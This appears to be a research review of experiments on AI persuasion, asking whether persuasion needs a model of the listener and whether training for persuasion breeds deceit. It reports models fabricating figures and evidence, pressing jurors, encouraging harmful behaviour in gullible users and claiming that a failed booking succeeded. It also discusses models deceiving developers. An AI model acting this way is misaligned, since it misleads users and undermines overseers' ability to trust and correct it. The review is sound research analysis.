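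In Experiment 3, a persuader could change what the target valued, which was impossible with the bot. The researchers think that o3 may have done this, and also that it won by flooding people with information. The evidence for flooding is weak. The number of distinct facts a persuader disclosed did not predict success in either experiment with people, and in Experiment 2 longer messages were associated with less success. But o3's messages were more than twice as long as people's, so it's hard to separate the effect of length from other differences between o3 and people. The count also covers only the nine facts in the game, so it misses most of the supporting detail o3 supplied. Larger trials that measure claim density are better suited to testing whether flooding works.

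### Whether persuasion and planning theory of mind come apart

Moore and colleagues conclude that planning theory of mind and persuasion are separable. o3 showed no sign of planning theory of mind against the bot, but it persuaded people at least as well as other people did. This counts against premise 1, that the plan's persuader needs a deep model of minds. At least in short conversations about unfamiliar policies, a persuader can do well without working out what its listener believes.

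But the opponents in these experiments were online workers paid $15 an hour plus $1 for each win, not professional campaigners, and their targets were not ministers with advisers and a position to defend. Moore and colleagues expect that people may do better than o3 against targets who think carefully about what they hear.

The first half of the conclusion is also weaker than it looks. In 2025 Moore and colleagues tested the models on four variants of the HIDDEN game. Hinting that the persuader might ask about preferences did little to improve success. But o1-preview won 60% of games after seeing an example of a well-played game, and 80% when it had to choose each move from a menu that included asking and disclosing, about as often as in REVEALED. These figures come from only 20 games per variant, but they suggest that o1-preview could use answers well and mostly failed to ask for them. In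 the terms defined earlier, that is closer to a gap in propensity than in capability, and anyone who wanted a better manipulator could supply the menu. GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more questions in the variants but didn't win more often, so failing to ask wasn't their only problem.

o3's results have other possible explanations. It may be poor at multi-step planning or at tracking who knows what, whether or not the task involves reasoning about minds. Its training on cooperative human conversation may have left it unprepared for a partner that never volunteers information. The classifier, GPT-4o, may also have added noise, since in a check of 74 messages it missed 8 of the 34 that contained disclosures.

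However, o3's success rose from 6% to 65% once it could see the bot's mental state, and it may also have improved substantially against people with their own values. So o3 can use a model of its target when given one. A campaign with detailed files on its audience would supply such a model, making o3's failure to ask questions matter much less.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of MindGames on a model newer than o3. Three studies from the summer of 2026 test related abilities and suggest that the newest models have overcome part of the problem.

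The closest experiment is in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), where models had to give each character a specified belief by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make a hotel guest wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, a model might let the guest watch the clock go in, send the guest out and then take the clock away. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. It completed 350 of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, while the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 209.

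This is a kind of planning theory of mind, but it resembles REVEALED more than HIDDEN. The model has information about what each character has seen, the characters go wherever it sends them, and it never has to find out what anyone wants.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model each receive a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one version, the first player knows both professions and the second knows only its own. The first player should then choose the word that fits the second player's profession, because the second has no reason to choose anything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the 14 models, almost always coordinated in this version, while most of the others did so in only 20–30% of games. Many failures occurred because models confused their own knowledge with their partner's. When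 neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. This need for a prompt resembles o1-preview's need for a menu, although here too the instructions state who knows what, so the players don't have to find out by asking.

The third study, *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), does hide the target's preferences. It had ten models try to persuade simulated clients whose detailed personal profiles they couldn't see. GPT-5.1 did best, with an average score of 5.8 out of 9 for its effect on the client. Showing the persuaders the profiles raised this score by 18% on average, and all ten models improved. So newer models still fail to find out everything about their listener that would help them. But this gap seems at least partly fixable. Han and colleagues also trained a separate model to infer the profile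 from the conversation, and it improved persuasion when the profile stayed hidden.

The 18% gain is much smaller than o3's gain against the bot, as one would expect when targets talk freely. This gain may not carry over to people. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played every client and judged every conversation. In a check with five people and 50 conversations, scores with human clients correlated only moderately with scores with their simulated counterparts.

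*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with models, suggests that models adapt little to the user by default. A user's conversational style had relatively little influence on which persuasive strategy a model used, while the topic and the model mattered much more. On present evidence, the best newer models track other people's knowledge well when told who knows what. It is unknown whether they would now ask the MindGames bot questions before arguing with it.

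### Withholding facts

The MindGames results suggest that modelling the target mattered most where success required withholding facts, though Moore and colleagues do not draw this inference. In every game, a target who knew all nine facts would reject the persuader's proposal, so the persuader can win against the bot only by withholding facts that would change its choice, which is deception by omission. To work out which facts to withhold, the persuader must know what the target wants and already knows.

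If all nine facts together instead favoured the persuader's proposal, the persuader could beat the same bot by reciting them, without asking any questions. By contrast, knowing people's groups in the example with three audiences helped an honest persuader more than a liar, because the liar could tell everyone the same appealing falsehood. The original MindGames rules prevent persuaders from giving the bot false information.

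Slater and colleagues similarly found, in a different setting, that models and people were both worse at planting false beliefs than true ones. The researchers point out that planting a false belief requires the planner to limit what a character sees. They take the difference as a good sign for safety, but it was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models, so it may not last.

The inference rests mainly on one unusual bot, which differs from people in several ways. The games with human targets had the same structure, so in principle they also required the persuader to withhold facts, yet o3 won many of them while asking hardly any questions. A cleaner test would keep the bot and compare games in which revealing every fact wins with games in which it loses.

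If the inference holds, it supports the persuasion proposal in one respect, because an AI would need a deep model of its audience mainly to hide the weaknesses of a bad case.

That wouldn't make an AI without such a model honest. In one of the Experiment 3 transcripts, o3 argued for a proposal on ocean energy. The game had told it only whether the proposal would raise or lower energy production, the health of marine ecosystems and the income of coastal communities. When the target asked how the proposal would help marine life, o3 made up a plan to spend 2% of project revenue on restoring kelp beds and coral. It also made up figures for the risk to fish and birds, and the target eventually chose its proposal. This one example doesn't show how often o3 did this, but it does show that o3 could deceive a person without first finding out what that person believed.

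## Experiments: what makes conversational AI persuasive

In the MindGames experiments, o3 persuaded people without first finding out what they believed, but its human rivals were online workers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against debating champions and professional fundraisers. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They also investigated why the AI won, which matters more for premise 1 than the fact that it won. If it won by reading its listeners better, persuasion at this level may well require deep modelling of minds, whereas a win from having more facts to hand would count against premise 1.

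### AI against expert persuaders

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners in four experiments. In the first three, listeners from an online panel rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers measured the shift in agreement, in percentage points, compared with a control group that had chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political subject. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

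The human persuaders came from four groups: a representative sample of UK laypeople, the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, elite debaters, and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy statements everyone would argue for, and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. The best four in each group except the laypeople won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the AI.

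| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every human group. It beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1) using its average across all three experiments, and by 6.0 points within the debaters' own experiment. Among 318 separate estimates of individual human persuaders' effects, the highest was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. Among listeners who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

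The format probably helped the AI somewhat. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, which meant debaters couldn't paste in prepared answers. Human persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Everyone communicated by text with strangers, and people may be more persuasive face to face or with someone who already trusts them. Still, these results are good evidence that AI can beat experts at persuasion in text.

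### Speed and volume

The table's last row comes from an attempt to help the humans catch up with the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

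A debater had typically taken 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore made some AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep to about 51 words on average. These limits eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), and its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

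Claim density also explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 conditions, each a type of human persuader or a version of the AI. It predicted differences among the human groups as well as among the AIs. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer significant. When they analyzed claims and words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

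The experiments give little sign that adding claims makes an AI less persuasive, at least up to a few dozen claims. It would do so if weak arguments dragged down strong ones, as in one version of the example with three audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims might help. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish between these. If the second is right, making many claims can substitute for knowing the listener.

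Claim density may not be the whole explanation, however. The 89% figure is based on averages over 13 conditions, so it doesn't measure how well claims predict whether a particular person will change their mind. The conditions also differed in many ways besides the number of claims. For example, a fluent model that answers every doubt at length will make more claims than a tired volunteer, but its answers may also be better.

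It is unclear why the coached debaters tied with the handicapped AI. An increase of 54%, which the researchers put at about 1.6 claims, implies that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation after coaching, while the handicapped AI made about 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the researchers' analysis assumes, and the debaters had followed the relationship between the two versions of the AI, they would have finished about 3.6 points behind the handicapped one. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, perhaps because they understood the listener, or the word limit may have weakened the AI's claims by leaving no room to explain them.

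Listeners rated the slower, terser AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They also felt less understood, by 6.8 points, and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6.4. A reply of 51 words has less room for facts and for responding to what the listener has just said. The experiment shows that the AI needs its high output to beat experts, but not that all of this output supplied information.

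The human persuaders' own accounts provide more direct evidence against the importance of reading people. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. The persuaders chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that attending to the listener made up for having fewer facts.

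### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

An earlier study provides better evidence about causes, because the researchers randomly assigned the model, its instructions and its training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, on the same 0 to 100 scale.

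| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

The first row suggests that AI persuasiveness will rise fairly slowly as models get larger. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but it disappeared among commercial models, probably because their developers had trained them so differently. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. OpenAI's further training had therefore increased persuasiveness by more than the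 researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The fourth row of the table is the main evidence that information causes persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The two sets of instructions that depended most on understanding the listener did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. These were moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. This result seems to count against premise 1, but it may only mean that these models were bad at using what they learned about people, which would be consistent with o3's failure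 to ask useful questions in MindGames.

Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all randomised conditions, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% for commercial models. The study did not randomly assign the claims themselves, so part of this relationship may reflect changes in a model's tone, confidence and relevance, which instructions to use evidence may also affect.

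The second and third rows are more favourable to premise 1. The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The predictor is a human model in the broad sense, and according to the argument in the theory section, this kind of search makes a persuader resemble a manipulator. Choosing replies this way made Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

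Most of this gain seems to have come from something the predictor had learned about replies other than how much information they contain. Choosing replies in this way added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 points a claim, that would account for about a third of a point, but persuasion rose by 2.32 points. The 0.3 figure comes from a different comparison, and may be too low for small models that make few claims to begin with. The predictor may have learned only to favour clear and relevant replies over muddled ones, without learning anything about beliefs and desires. That would also explain why it helped the commercial models so little. In another test, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

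### Evidence against the information explanation

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried the same information instructions on newer models and found no overall benefit. Their two experiments, with 19,145 participants, covered the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second, the instructions appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive but roughly halved the effect of GPT-5. With a plain request to persuade, GPT-5 increased the share of people on its side by about 20 percentage points. With the information instructions, it managed 11. (These are shares of people, not points on an agreement scale, so they aren't comparable with the earlier figures.)

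Chen and his co-authors also had one of OpenAI's models rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with attitude change. Challenging the listener and hedging were each associated with less persuasion. The other seven strategies, including asking about the listener's situation and responding directly to what the listener had said, were associated with more. If these strategies caused the persuasion, then adapting to the listener matters more than the 2025 study suggested.

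Chen and colleagues warn against reading these associations as causal. The strategy most strongly linked to persuasion was suggesting concrete action, such as calling a state representative, and a chatbot is more likely to suggest this to someone who already seems convinced. A friendly exchange in which the chatbot responds to the listener's points may also be more likely with such a person. The researchers also did not count claims. Their rating for sources and numbers does not measure claim density, because a conversation can contain dozens of checkable statements without naming a source.

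Their result for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, because they assigned the instructions at random. Telling a model to use evidence evidently doesn't reliably make every model more persuasive. Perhaps GPT-5 already used enough evidence by default, and the instruction made it drop other things that worked. Its plain conversations contained unusually many suggestions for action. It would help to know how many claims GPT-5 made under each set of instructions. If the plain version made fewer claims and still persuaded more people, claim density would be a much less plausible general explanation.

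### Accuracy

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims made by the AIs, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. However, the changes that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. Instructions to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. That version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points.

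The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations in which the combination of model, instructions and training should have been most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The conversations contained about 22 claims each, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

This does not imply that falsehoods persuade better than truths. A model that must produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones it can recall. To test whether lying helps, the researchers told one large open model to make up information. It was no more persuasive than under ordinary instructions to use facts, and if anything slightly less. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. The comparison across conditions provides better evidence. Inaccurate claims had no additional association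 with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

In the 2026 study, the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion between the 13 conditions, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that the number of claims drives persuasion, whether or not the claims are accurate. Listeners were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". False claims were as closely associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

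This partly favors the persuasion proposal. If true and false claims work about equally well, an AI that makes only true ones may lose little persuasive power, provided it has enough of them. But an AI that fills gaps in its knowledge with invented figures will probably convince audiences just as well, and its builders will discover the fabrication only if they check. None of these studies measured how many relevant facts the persuaders left out.

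### Information about the listener

Personalisation, or fitting a message to facts about its recipient, tests premise 1 more directly. If persuasion depends on understanding the listener, an AI should be more persuasive when given more information about them. The measured benefit varies across trials.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit from tailoring messages to their readers. They showed 8,587 Americans a single 200-word message by GPT-4. Some read a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, religion or party. These messages moved people by 4.8 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a generic message, a difference that was not significant. Using nine facts worked no better than using one. Messages tailored to the wrong facts moved people by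 3.1 points, significantly less than the generic message.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported an apparently large benefit from personalization. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, and some opponents received six demographic facts about the person they were debating. Compared with human opponents who lacked these facts, GPT-4 with the facts had 81% higher odds of bringing people closer to its side. Human opponents did no better when they had the facts.

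But the 81% combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of the facts. The effect of personalisation alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed that value to a calculation error and corrected it to 0.07. The estimated benefit is 49% higher odds, with an interval from −3% to 128%. Personalisation might therefore have helped a great deal or not at all, and *Author Correction* advises caution in attributing GPT-4's success to it.

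The 2025 study is the most precise. It tested three ways of giving the AI information about the listener, which added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than one point. Unlike the other two trials, it gave the AI each listener's starting opinion on the issue, a written explanation of that opinion, and sometimes nine more facts.

| Trial | What the AI learned | Format | Benefit over the same AI without it |
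|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | One 200-word message | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Debate, one or two sentences per stage | 49% higher odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion on the issue and reasons for it, sometimes with nine other facts | Conversation of up to ten turns | 0.43 points, significant |

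Some of the disagreement arises because the studies used different kinds of personal information. Age and sex are poor guides to someone's view of a particular policy, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have fallen back on stereotypes. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective messages for people with particular personality traits or moral values, in areas from marketing to health. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also attributes the success of personalisation to such psychological information. A supporter of premise 1 would predict this, since someone's values are closer to what a deep human model would contain. But the 2025 study gave the AI people's own reasons for their views, which are surely more useful than their age, and still found only a small benefit.

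How much the AI can write may matter more. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. In the 2025 study it had up to ten turns and could make many arguments. Knowing the listener should help more in Salvi's debates, as the example with three audiences suggests. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying both message length and information about the listener.

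Personalisation also helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research that political messages tend to move people in similar ways whatever their background. If the same argument for a policy works best on nearly everyone, even perfect knowledge of the listener adds little. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which reports two studies of AI-written donation appeals, suggests that the benefit of personalisation varies with the setting. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, while appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse in both. This last finding, which matches the 2024 result, suggests that guessing wrongly about people can be less effective than treating them all alike.

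In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with critics that their result did not prove AI personalisation is ineffective, and said they expected later experiments to find some advantage. Later evidence supports that expectation, though the advantage seems small in ordinary political conversation.

### Donations and lasting effects

Changing someone's rating on a survey is much easier than changing what they do. In the last of the 2026 study's four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each listener a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors gave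 larger amounts.

Here too, the AI had instructions to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves. But listeners rated it furthest above the canvassers for helping them form a plan to give and for leading them from a small commitment to a larger one. The second is an old sales technique that relies on human psychology rather than facts about the charity. The AI scored higher on every item, so people who had just donated may have rated it highly on everything. Still, the evidence that facts alone explain the AI's success is weaker for donations than for opinions. The researchers also cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

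The effects had largely faded by September 2026, when 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it is hard to see how that would exaggerate the fading. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so much of the fading may happen after the first month.

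### Whether the AI needed a deep model of its listeners

These experiments make premise 1 less plausible for an AI that beats experts. The AI did not need information about its listener, which made it less than a point more persuasive. Asking it to draw people out or appeal to their values made it less persuasive. Making it write less removed its advantage over the best human persuaders.

However, no experiment tested an AI that lacked a model of humans. Even without personalisation, the AI read everything the listener wrote and could change its argument in response. It had also learned from an enormous amount of text by and about people. The personalisation trials therefore measured the value of extra data about a listener, not the value of understanding one. *Ψ-Bench*, the benchmark with simulated clients, is consistent with the trials. Over six turns, the persuaders' scores for adapting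 to the client stopped rising before their scores for changing the client's mind did. This shows that they kept persuading after their adaptation stopped improving, but it doesn't show that adapting was useless.

Comparing conversations with fixed messages also leaves the question open. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and GPT-4.5's advantage was 52%. Some of this advantage could come from answering the listener's particular doubts. But a conversation also has room for many more claims than a 200-word message, and the number of claims could explain the advantage instead.

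A better experiment would show listeners the replies that an AI had written to someone else with a similar opinion, so that they saw the same number of claims in the same style, but none chosen for them. If these replies were nearly as persuasive as a real conversation, modelling the individual would have contributed little, although the AI might still be relying on general knowledge of what people find convincing. If they were much less persuasive, premise 1 would become considerably more plausible again, even though giving the AI data files about the listener adds almost nothing to its persuasiveness.

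None of the experiments tested persuasion strong enough to move a government. The listeners were members of the public who spent a quarter of an hour on a policy they had no power over, and most of the change in their views was gone within a year. A minister would also hear from opponents and would have to defend the decision for much longer. The 2026 study found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Ministers have staff who supply facts and check other people's. If the AI's advantage comes mainly from having more facts than its rivals, that advantage may be smallest with the people the proposal most needs to convince. The AI would then need another way to persuade them, and a detailed understanding of what each of them wants is an obvious candidate.

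## Experiments: whether training a model to persuade makes it deceive

If honest persuasion and deceit require the same skills, as premise 2 states, training a model only to persuade should also make it better at deceiving. Several teams have tested something close to this by rewarding models for winning over an audience and then checking how truthful the models remained. Other researchers changed only the instructions, telling a model to lie freely or to use only accurate claims.

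### False claims, deceived audiences and deceived developers

The simplest risk is that the model makes more false claims. It may do so by mistake, as when a model invents a reference for an essay. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, call such errors non-strategic deception when they mislead people.

The model might also deceive its audience deliberately, though philosophers disagree about whether language models have the beliefs or intentions that this would require. Jones and Bergen avoid this dispute by calling deception strategic when it depends on rewards or instructions. A strategically deceptive model can give the true answer, but gives a false one when its rewards or instructions favor doing so.

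The model might also deceive the developers who oversee it, for example by behaving well only during tests or by claiming to have followed a rule that it broke. Only this kind of deception bears directly on loss of control. A persuader that lies to voters can do a lot of harm, but developers who can see it lying can retrain it or switch it off.

False claims, deliberate deception and deception of developers each require different evidence. A fact-checker can count false claims without knowing anything about the model. To show deliberate deception, researchers need some sign that the model could have recognised the claim as false. To show deception of developers, they need to compare what the model does or reports under oversight with what it does without it.

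### How a reward for persuasion reinforces falsehood

Suppose that a model writes two sales pitches for each product, simulated customers pick the better one, and the developers train the model to imitate the winners. Let *p* be the share of pitches that contain a false claim, and *w* the chance that such a pitch beats an honest one. The share of winning pitches that contain a false claim is then

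*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*.

If *p* is 1%, *w* is 60%, and the model copies the winners faithfully, one round of training raises the share of false pitches to about 1.2%, ten rounds to 6%, and twenty to 29%. This happens even though nobody asked the model to lie, and the model doesn't have to know that the claims are false. The share grows as long as false pitches win slightly more often than honest ones and customers can't check the claims.

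If *w* is exactly 50%, the share doesn't change. The experiments on claim density suggest that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, which would put *w* near 50% if the model only replaced true claims with false ones. But a model can also add false claims to its true ones, and a pitch with more claims will probably win more often.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who compared two messages at a time and explained their choices.

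El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages, which in effect teaches it a simple human model. GPT-4o then judged whether the messages misrepresented their sources. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

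| Task and model | Gain (points) | Faulty messages before (%) | Faulty messages after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

A fault here means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks. Faults became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

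The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. In their abstract, El and Zou report 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. They also pair a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

The false claims also can't explain most of Llama's gain in persuasiveness. The share of its sales pitches containing them rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional one had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, together they would account for less than 0.2 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. Unless GPT-4o missed much subtler exaggeration, Llama became more persuasive almost entirely by other means, and its developers could have removed the extra falsehoods without making it much less persuasive.

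Some of the falsehoods may be a by-product of writing in more detail, since a model that learns to include figures has more opportunities to get them wrong. In one example, the untrained model described a bombing in Quetta without giving any numbers. After rejection fine-tuning, it correctly reported at least 78 deaths, but after text feedback, it reported 80.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. The models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, but disinformation in elections did not rise overall. The rise in falsehood therefore depended on the task and the audience. El and Zou also ran one test with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the persuasive gain carried over to real readers, at least in sales.

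### A courtroom with a fixed record

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger rise in falsehood in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial has a fixed list of evidence, and any evidence the prosecutor adds counts as fabricated. A larger Qwen model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

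When the juror started at 10%, training the 4-billion-parameter model increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points, out of a possible 90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Almost every trial contained at least one, compared with 73% when the juror started out neutral. The prosecutors also learned to press the juror directly, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

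These models probably fabricated so much more than El and Zou's partly because the fixed record limited the true claims they could make. A model would run out of true claims sooner if the juror was harder to persuade. A persuader that could search for more evidence would have less need to fabricate it.

Wei and colleagues also examined 8,800 conversations to see which strategies were correlated with conviction. False information, misrepresentation and pressure had some of the strongest correlations, but logical argument did well too. The reward did nothing to prevent dishonesty, though it didn't favour it as such.

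Wei and colleagues tested whether the models knew they were inventing evidence by showing them their own fabrications and asking whether each was a true fact about the case. They asked once outside the trial and once during it, when a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer. As training went on, the models became worse at spotting the fabrications, even though the fabrications became easier to spot. The models also made more mistakes during the trial than outside it. The researchers conclude that some fabrications are deception and others are hallucinations, in which the model fails to recognise that the claim is unsupported.

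This test works only if the model answers honestly. A prosecutor that tells the judge a claim it invented is true may be confused, or it may be continuing to deceive the judge. Confusion seems more likely in models this small, but the same answers from a much more capable model would be hard to interpret.

These results only partly support premise 2. Training for persuasion did produce deceit, but the models were small, and part of what they learned was to lose track of the evidence, which is not what one would expect from a model becoming skilled at manipulation. Inventing a witness requires little insight into the juror. The juror was also a language model, and people may be less persuaded by invented evidence.

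### Training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a model can learn to mislead only some people. They trained Llama-3-8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. When only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. It identified them from their descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't say that they were gullible.

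The AI therefore needed some model of its users to choose its victims, but a crude one was enough. It only had to learn which user descriptions went with which ratings, not why. This suggests that a persuader with only a table of what works on whom could still do harm. However, most of the users already wanted the harmful thing, so the AI was learning to please them more than to persuade them.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

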